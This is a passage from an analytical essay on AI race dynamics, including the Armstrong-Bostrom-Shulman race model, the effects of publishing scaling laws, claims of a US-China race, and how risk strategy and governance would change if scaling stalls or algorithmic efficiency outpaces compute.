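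In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race of this kind between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

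Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Each team then picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do, and its choice depends on what it knows:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose *s* = μ/(*en*).
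- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

Safety stops at 1 if a formula gives more. With μ = 2, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
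|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in the model because a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. For two teams with both μ and *e* at 0.5, the extra knowledge lowers the risk from 78 to 67 per cent.

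Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 had almost no information, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Scaling laws reduced some of that uncertainty. A lab that trusts them can estimate what its chips will achieve and use a rival's chips to guess how far along the rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge alone would raise the risk.

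But if progress depends mainly on compute, a lab may gain less by skimping on safety, which corresponds to a larger μ. If two teams with *e* = 1 go from no information and μ = 1 to full information and μ = 2, the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 42 per cent. So we can't infer from the model whether publishing scaling laws made a disaster more likely.

The model also leaves out time, so it can't show whether anyone sped up. It fixes the number of teams, although a persuasive idea may bring in new ones. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that developers need some kinds of safety to make an AI work, and suggested adding a government regulator. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information and different levels of enmity between teams.

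### Grading the historical links

The evidence is much better on whether belief in scaling motivated people than on whether it sped up a race:

| Event | Evidence that belief in scaling contributed | Evidence that this belief sped up a race |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling laws, 2019–2020 | Strong for OpenAI, weak for rivals | Moderate for the discovery, weak for its publication |
| Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Strong | Weak |
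| Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | Weak | Weak, though ChatGPT itself clearly did |
| "Situational Awareness", 2024 | Strong | Weak |
| US commission's call for an AGI programme, 2024 | Moderate | Weak |

OpenAI's own staff acted on the scaling laws first. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's founders worked out the laws in 2019, and that these results partly justified training GPT-3, a project the same team led. The account comes directly from people involved, though they wrote it years later. It also means OpenAI didn't need the published paper to decide on GPT-3.

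Publication could have mattered more to rivals. They evidently took the paper seriously, since they followed its advice on dividing compute between model size and data. But OpenAI announced GPT-3 only four months after the paper, so rivals could have been responding to the model instead. They also had other sources for the idea. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar power laws for several kinds of neural network in 2017.

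The largest training runs did not start growing faster either. Anthropic says the compute used in them was already growing tenfold a year when its founders first graphed it, before they worked out the scaling laws. Heim and Koessler later put the growth at about fourfold a year. Growth might have slowed even more without the paper, but the totals show no acceleration to attribute to it.

Anthropic's founding is the clearest case of belief in scaling leading to a new competitor. The company argues that scaling could bring very powerful AI within a decade, that the worst safety problems might appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concludes that safety researchers need access to frontier models, and therefore an organisation that can work with such models and puts safety first.

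The same essay warns that rapid progress could set off races between companies or nations. Anthropic says it tried not to contribute by keeping most of its capabilities research unpublished. It says it also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, using it for safety research and beginning to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

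In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss the strong incentives that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would have to accelerate, or how the company's work would affect other labs. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, which makes his objection stronger. But showing that it sped up the race would require evidence that OpenAI or Google did something earlier because of Anthropic. Their customers and their rivalry with each other also gave them reasons to hurry.

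Google's response to ChatGPT was much more visible. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022, weeks after the launch, that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories that April. But Google had trained PaLM, a model much larger than GPT-3, before ChatGPT came out, and its researchers knew about scaling. The new development was that a rival had a popular product that might draw people away from Google's search engine.

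In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Aschenbrenner tied his compute-based forecast to rivalry between states. He wanted the United States to spend on the order of a trillion dollars on computing and power to stay ahead of China. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he seems to assume both that China wouldn't attack first and that American leaders would use the lead for safety.

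The essay's effect on policy is hard to separate from what came before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that many people read the essay and that its author then started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion. But the article traces the argument in Washington to earlier sources. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress in 2021, and the first broad export controls followed in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Officials became more worried about AGI after that release.

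Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress and can't create such a programme. Given the timing, the essay could have influenced the recommendation, but the comparison to the Manhattan Project was not new. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

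### Whether China was racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the race between the United States and China was largely a story told in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that many people promoting the story of a US-China race stand to profit from it.

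Some of that promotion was clearly meant to prevent regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would let China take the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such language encouraged politicians to give up regulation at home, and quotes a House Republican who said the country was in an "arms race" with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, both the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell spoke of beating China. This agreement gave companies a persuasive argument to use with either party, though it doesn't show that the senators were wrong.

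The story had some basis in Chinese policy. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though that didn't necessarily mean building AGI first. American technology and defence companies soon began citing the plan. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) described an AI race as long established, a year before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

When Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing, Chinese policy mostly aimed to spread AI through the economy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. After Chinese models began to match Western ones, the government used a policy called AI+ to push harder for businesses to adopt AI. The Wire China found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI.

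That was still broadly true in 2026. China's new Five-Year Plan, published in March, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, which a Transformer article describes as cautious. The article also says the government had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would probably require. The article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because its author was writing a paper with him, but anyone can check the published plans.

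The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that China's biggest AI firms share this ambition, while most others concentrate on robotics and other applications. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing in public, and published plans can't rule out a secret programme.

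Belief in scaling also seems weaker in China. Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, argues that AGI needs a body that can act on the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, agrees and doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. This fits the idea that belief in scaling encourages racing, but the cause could run the other way, since Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and so have less reason to bet on a method that needs so many.

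A mistaken belief in a race could still start one. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, illustrates this with a simple game between two players. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe instead. The best choice depends on that chance:

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Best choice |
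|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
| 45–90% | Build only if the other player will |
| Above 90% | Don't build |

In the middle range, both players are better off if neither builds, but a player who expects the other to build will build too. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages aren't estimates for real countries. The game shows only how a false report about a rival could become self-fulfilling.

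There is little evidence that spreading belief in scaling sped up AI races. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said that America's AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China, but this is one person's account. Axios reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, so the rhetoric hasn't prevented talks.

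### Should safety-minded people have kept quiet?

People can usually warn about a dangerous technology without explaining how to make it. This is harder with scaling, because a developer who hears the warning that much larger models will be much more capable also learns what to build. Someone who believed in scaling in 2019 and feared the consequences therefore had a reason to say nothing.

Grace's essay is a good starting point for the case for silence, though she doesn't argue for complete silence herself. Among many ways to slow AI down, she suggests that labs could publish less research that helps their competitors, and that journals could confirm that a result is correct without releasing the details. She compares this to how Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. But she also wants people to tell the world that AI is becoming dangerous,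 so her proposals would hide methods while publicising risks.

She thinks even a few years' delay could be valuable, because safety research, public opinion and relations between countries could improve in that time. Competitors might also have missed the idea for longer than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Still, AI researchers were already building larger models when OpenAI published its scaling laws, so they were less likely to overlook the pattern.

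One reply is that the results were already public. This is a good defence of Branwen, who wrote his essay after OpenAI had released GPT-3 and the scaling laws, but a poor defence of OpenAI, which chose to release them. Secrecy also became less useful once others knew the general idea. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, and rivals still caught up.

Others reply that researchers couldn't warn people about scaling without explaining it. Lawmakers would have had little reason to regulate the largest training runs if nobody had told them why size mattered. Researchers could have briefed officials privately, but lawmakers need reasons they can give in public. Researchers also couldn't control what people concluded. Aschenbrenner, like many supporters of a pause, expected larger models to become dangerous, but he wanted the United States to build them faster.

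Anthropic replies with its founding argument that careful people need to be at the frontier, where they can also build safety methods into real systems. It says staying behind would leave decisions to less careful companies. Grace is sceptical because if a superhuman AI would pursue its own goals no matter who switched it on, its makers' good intentions would matter little. She accepts that the real world is messier and says she would still give up a lot to have a say in such decisions. Anthropic has since used its position to propose safety laws, and it delayed a training run to improve security. But its models also put pressure on rivals to keep up.

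### Which counterfactuals the evidence can settle

American politicians and companies were already talking about an AI race with China before OpenAI published its scaling laws, so we can be confident that they would have done so anyway. Former OpenAI staff say the company had the evidence it needed to train GPT-3 without publishing anything. Anthropic's founders believed in scaling because of their own experiments, not public enthusiasm for the idea.

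It is much less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had kept both the scaling laws and GPT-3 secret. Baidu's paper suggests that someone else would have found the pattern, but it doesn't show when a company would have spent millions of dollars acting on it. Rivals' budget documents from early 2020 would help separate the effects of the two releases. If a rival approved a much larger training run after the scaling-laws paper in January but before GPT-3 in May, publishing the paper probably had an effect of its own. If they all waited until after GPT-3, GPT-3 is the more likely cause.

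The American commission's drafts and witness statements could show whether its members relied on Aschenbrenner or had already decided to recommend an AGI programme. Judging whether Anthropic made its competitors hurry would require knowing their internal reasons for release dates and training budgets.

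## Revising risk strategy if scaling stalls

Governments and safety organisations that plan around rapid AI progress would need a different strategy if larger training runs stopped producing much better models. How much they would need to change depends on the cause of the stall. A shortage of electricity ends when new power stations open, but a training method that has reached its limits could hold progress back until somebody invents another.

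### Telling one slowdown from another

| What has happened | Sign |
|---|---|
| Compute has stopped growing | The largest runs and research budgets level off, but extra compute still helps as much as before |
| Good data has run out | Larger models beat smaller ones by less than scaling laws predict, especially on subjects where developers can't generate and check new examples |
| Returns have fallen | Loss keeps falling as predicted, but testers and users notice less and less difference |
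| Developers have moved compute to another use | Pre-training loss levels off while results on tasks keep improving |

If compute has stopped growing, the chip market gives a clue to the reason. When money is short, companies cancel orders and the price of renting a chip falls. When chips are short, that price rises. When electricity is short, companies own chips they can't switch on.

Falling returns are easy to mistake for a failure of the scaling laws, which already predict them. Under Kaplan's formula, steady progress requires compute to grow by a constant factor each year. If compute grew by only a fixed amount each year, progress would slow even though the law still held.

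Moving compute to another use isn't a stall at all, but it looks like one to anybody who watches only pre-training.

### The false alarm of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading labs' newest models were disappointing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly and that the company was developing new techniques to compensate. Insiders told Bloomberg, in an article republished by TechCentral, that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had fallen short of its target, partly for lack of coding data. They also said that a new version of Google's Gemini was below the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. Hu and Tong (2024) reported in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion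 of scaling, said gains from pre-training had plateaued.

Some policy analysts concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) of Georgetown saw mounting evidence that exponential growth might be ending. The think tank CFG disagreed in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, pointing out that pre-training is only one part of AI development.

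CFG was right. OpenAI had already released a preview of its reasoning model o1, and other labs were working on similar models. DeepSeek's R1 came out less than two months after Sparks's article. Developers were now using more compute for reinforcement learning and inference, and the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising.

The reports still seem to have described pre-training accurately. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text that they hadn't seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. That adds up to less than 0.09 over the whole period, about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5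 to GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's pre-training therefore seems to have improved little in the three years after GPT-4, even as its models became far more capable.

### Where the trends stood in November 2026

Pre-training has since recovered. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times the earlier rate. OpenAI attributes the faster decline more to long-term research and investment in compute than to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. However, the loss is measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more code of that kind could lower it without making a model better at everything.

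Progress is also fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found in its November update continued exponential gains on these tasks but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

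OpenAI's records of its own research show the same mixture of rapid growth and modest reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so their time horizon at 23 per cent success more than doubled. But even in October they failed more than half of the shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that OpenAI's time horizon at 80 per cent success has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

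A 12-person panel convened by Stanford University was more pessimistic about scaling. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) writes that the panel thinks developers are running short of good new data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It published its report 12 days before OpenAI released its loss figures, which are evidence against a current stall in pre-training, at least at that company.

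### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

Compute could still stop growing at its recent pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what that would do to METR's time horizon. They start from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC) \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The time horizon, *Y*, depends on training compute, *C*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*, and the exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into growth at a proportional rate. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that

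$$\text{growth rate of time horizon} = c \times \text{growth rate of research compute}$$

where research compute covers both training and experiments, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute grows only twofold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 14 months. This slowdown would delay more demanding milestones by longer. Going from 16 hours to a working month would take 47 months instead of 24, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 98 instead of 49.

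Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on spending projections OpenAI made in 2025, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Allowing for that levelling-off lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The exact dates are very uncertain because the evidence comes from only two families of models.

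The forecast also excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. The model assumes that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. METR's assessment of Anthropic casts doubt on this assumption. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

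An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues gives a formula that includes labour. With their figures, about a third of the growth in time horizon would continue after compute stopped growing if AI labour grew as fast as compute had. That assumption is generous, because AI systems doing research need chips too.

Toby Ord also predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He thought developers could increase compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again. After that, he expected this source of rapid gains to fade. He also expected benchmarks to hide some of the slowdown, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to test.

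*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute would keep growing even if investment levelled off as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, so together they increase it tenfold every 1.6 years. Whitfill and colleagues would expect the gain from algorithms to shrink as compute for experiments grew more slowly. The two sides mainly disagree about whether improving algorithms requires ever more compute for experiments.

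The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, treated a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. METR's later findings at Anthropic make acceleration look more likely than it did in February, but they don't rule out a shortage of compute afterwards.

### Why followers would catch up

In a stall, the leading models would stop moving ahead while other developers continued to learn how to match them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that followers would close most of the gap even without a stall. They compare a leader whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget. Both also benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. With the scaling law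 that Gundlach and colleagues use, the difference in loss after *t* years is roughly

$$0.85\left(3.9^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

| Years | Leader's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks because the leader has less error left to remove. If the leader's budget stopped growing after five years, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

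Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers' lead is only temporary, which gives regulators a "governance window" in which they can concentrate on a few companies. After that, limits on total compute may not stop frontier abilities from spreading. Regulators would need to monitor far more systems or control something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

The result depends on a small difference in loss being unimportant, but OpenAI's figures suggest that small differences can matter. Its models' loss fell by only about 0.11 between GPT-4 and the models that the company credits with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. That drop and the 0.09 gap found by Gundlach and colleagues were measured on different text, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap could still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their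 model may fail for reinforcement learning and for contests in which a slight advantage decides the winner.

Followers would catch up less completely if developers had moved compute to inference. A small company might match the leader's model but be unable to pay for long reasoning on every question. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this shift would make access to the best AI more unequal.

### Which decisions change

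**Use and deployment.** People would keep finding new uses for models that had stopped improving. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. That share could grow fivefold and still be less than a third of working time. Rules on how hospitals, employers and banks use AI would therefore become more valuable and go out of date more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor already favour this kind of policy, for reasons that don't depend on a stall.

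If AI capabilities stopped growing while continuing to spread, defenders would face more attackers, but the attackers' tools would stay much the same. Governments could then make lasting progress on resilience by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, whereas a defence built while models are improving quickly may fail against the next model.

If scaling stalls, safety organisations could support longer research projects. Suppose a two-year project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 per cent and a ten-year project would cut it by 10 per cent, but only if they finish before dangerous AI arrives. If their chances of finishing in time are 90 and 15 per cent, the expected reductions are 1.8 and 1.5 per cent, so the two-year project is the better choice. If a stall raises those chances to 98 and 50 per cent, the expected reductions become about 2 and 5 per cent,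 and the ten-year project is better.

A legal compute threshold based on the largest training run is meant to catch new dangers early. If scaling stalled, the models that crossed it would mostly repeat abilities that regulators had already examined. Kumar and Manning forecast a steady number of models above one-tenth of the largest run, but they assumed that the largest run would keep growing. Once it stopped growing, a rising number of models from other developers would cross the threshold. Officials would do better to test for abilities and put more effort into tracking who has them.

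If scaling stalled, a pause on large training runs would gain little time because those runs would no longer produce much, and a crash programme to reach AGI first would be hard to justify. But governments could use the slowdown to agree on rules for later. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs set common limits on loss and not pass them until they can monitor their models better. Companies would accept such a limit more easily if none of them expected to reach it soon. If chips continued to accumulate, a new method could use them all at once, so the agreement would need to cover methods other than pre-training.

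### The costs of having been wrong

People who had warned that dangerous AI was only a few years away would lose credibility, and some of that loss would be fair. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, and one gave a 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 while the other gave 20 per cent. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50 to 27 per cent, because the first gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance and the second gave it 80 per cent. That is a large drop but well short of dismissal. Many people would probably dismiss the risk along with the date. Forecasters can limit this by publishing probabilities and saying which of their recommendations would still apply if AGI came later.

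An investment crash could do wider damage. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's expected spending on computing at $1.3 trillion through 2030 and says some sort of correction "seems inevitable". Stanford's panel noted that Nvidia alone accounted for over 15 per cent of the American stock market's gains in 2025. A crash could also stall scaling, because companies need to borrow to build larger data centres. Safety teams would compete for money with their employers' other needs, and less cautious buyers might get bankrupt companies' chips cheaply.

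The most dangerous mistake would be to dismantle oversight and then have none when a new method appears. Byrnes thinks superintelligence could arrive within about two years of such a method's first impressive result. A government might need that long just to recruit new testers and write new rules. The 2024 episode gave much less notice, since DeepSeek released R1 within weeks of the articles about a plateau.

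Governments need stronger evidence to close an evaluation team than to postpone a power line. OpenAI's pre-training was nearly flat for about three years, but AI progress continued, so officials should look for a slowdown in several indicators at once, including how well AI performs real work. They could first cancel expensive policies that are easy to restart, and keep the staff and legal powers that would take years to rebuild.

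| Policy | If scaling continues | If scaling stalls | Holds under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests and incident reports | Needed for each new frontier model | Needed as more developers catch up | Both |
| Rules on use and deployment | Useful, but need frequent revision | More useful, and last longer | Both |
| Resilience to attacks and accidents | Has to keep improving | Can catch up with known abilities | Both |
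| Monitoring of new training methods | Useful | Essential | Both |
| Emergency powers held in reserve | Ready for a sudden advance | Ready for a change of method | Both |
| Chip export controls | Delay rivals and limit how many copies they run | Mainly limit copies | Both, but weaker in a stall |
| Safety research lasting ten years or more | May finish too late | More likely to finish in time | Mainly a stall |
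| Compute thresholds | Help to find new dangers early | Mostly catch known abilities | Continued scaling |
| Pause or cap on the largest runs | Could gain time | Gains little | Continued scaling |
| Public credit for ever larger training runs | Could pay off if value grows faster than cost | Likely to lose money | Continued scaling |

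## Revising risk strategy if algorithmic progress decouples from compute

Better algorithms could make training compute a poor guide to capability even if scaling never stalls. Smaller developers might use less compute to reach abilities that leading labs already have, as DeepSeek partly did with V3. Leading labs might also reach new abilities without larger training runs. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this may already be happening.

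Governments need to respond differently when smaller developers catch up than when leading labs advance. When smaller developers catch up, many people have a capability that experts have already had time to study. A new capability at a leading lab is limited to a few companies, but outsiders may not know that it exists.

Chips would still matter if researchers needed them for experiments. A lab could keep its final training runs the same size while using more compute every year to find better methods, so a rule that counts only the compute in the final run would miss most of what the lab was doing.

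### How fast efficiency rises

Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and produced the usual estimate, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) also uses this figure. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gain at about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimated 16- to 60-fold for developers catching up with an ability someone else already had.

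These differences matter a great deal after a couple of years. Suppose a model costs $140 million to train today and chips get no cheaper:

| Yearly gain | Time until matching the model takes a hundredth of the compute | Cost of matching it after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 years | $16 million |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.6 years | $3.9 million |
| 16-fold (Scher, low) | 1.7 years | $550,000 |
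| 60-fold (Scher, high) | 1.1 years | $39,000 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Post-training can raise a model's test scores without improving its predictions, so an estimate based on test scores will usually be higher. Developers who are catching up also have help the leaders lacked, since they know the ability is possible and can copy published methods or train on the leading model's answers. Scher's figures therefore don't measure how fast the leaders are improving.

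The gain also depends on the size of the training run. The estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements measured in small models could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

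An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an old method and a new one do equally well at 10^17 FLOP, but loss falls with compute to the power 0.04 under the old method and 0.05 under the new one. At a larger compute budget, *C*, the new method saves a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{10^{17}}\right)^{0.25}$$

The new method cuts the compute needed tenfold at 10^21 FLOP and a hundredfold at 10^25 FLOP, so a small developer gains much less from adopting it than a large one does.

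If future improvements follow this pattern, small developers will catch up more slowly than the average figures imply, and leading labs will gain less from new algorithms if their training runs stop growing. Scher's much higher estimates suggest that small developers will catch up faster. Both results can be right, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly studied changes in pre-training up to 2023, while recent developers could also copy strong models. Officials would do better to check that a policy works under both threefold and sixtyfold progress than to plan around a single number.

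### Who benefits from a better method

Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance, and "performance effect" for the better models that a fixed budget buys. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Suppose a rich developer can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP, at a cost of about $1.4 billion, and a poor one can afford 10^25, at about $14 million. With present methods, a model that finds simple software flaws takes 10^26 FLOP, one that breaks into a well-defended company takes 10^27, and one that can shut down a power grid takes 10^28. Then somebody finds a method that is ten times as efficient:

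| Who gains from the method | Rich developer's effective compute | Poor developer's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100× |
| Both | 10^28 | 10^26 | 100× |
| Only the rich developer, which keeps it secret | 10^28 | 10^25 | 1,000× |
| Only the poor developer, because the rich one already used it | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10× |

When both developers gain, the poor developer can find simple flaws for the first time (the access effect), and the rich developer's model can now shut down a power grid (the performance effect).

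Pilz and colleagues expect leading labs to find improvements of their own and keep them secret, which would widen their lead over other developers. Efficiency also rises when other developers catch up, but that narrows the lead. A regulator who knows only that efficiency rose tenfold can't tell which happened.

After both developers adopt the method, the poor one still needs a hundredfold gain to threaten the power grid. If its budget doesn't change, that takes between 1.1 and 4.2 years on the estimates above. Society has that long to protect the grid after the rich developer discovers the danger, provided the developer tells someone.

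A lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program would add little value.

### Whether research needs large amounts of compute

If finding better algorithms takes many chips, governments can slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. To test whether it does take many chips, Barnett examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he found the original paper, added up the FLOP used in its experiments and noted the combined speed of the chips.

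Many of the improvements took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That much compute costs less than $100 at the rental price used earlier for training runs. A quarter of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a large cluster for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100s.

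Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have made under a compute cap. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of them, as would limiting each team to eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

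Caps may become more effective, though. Compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year among projects that used a measurable amount. If that growth continues, the typical project will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, nearly a third of the compute used to pre-train V3.

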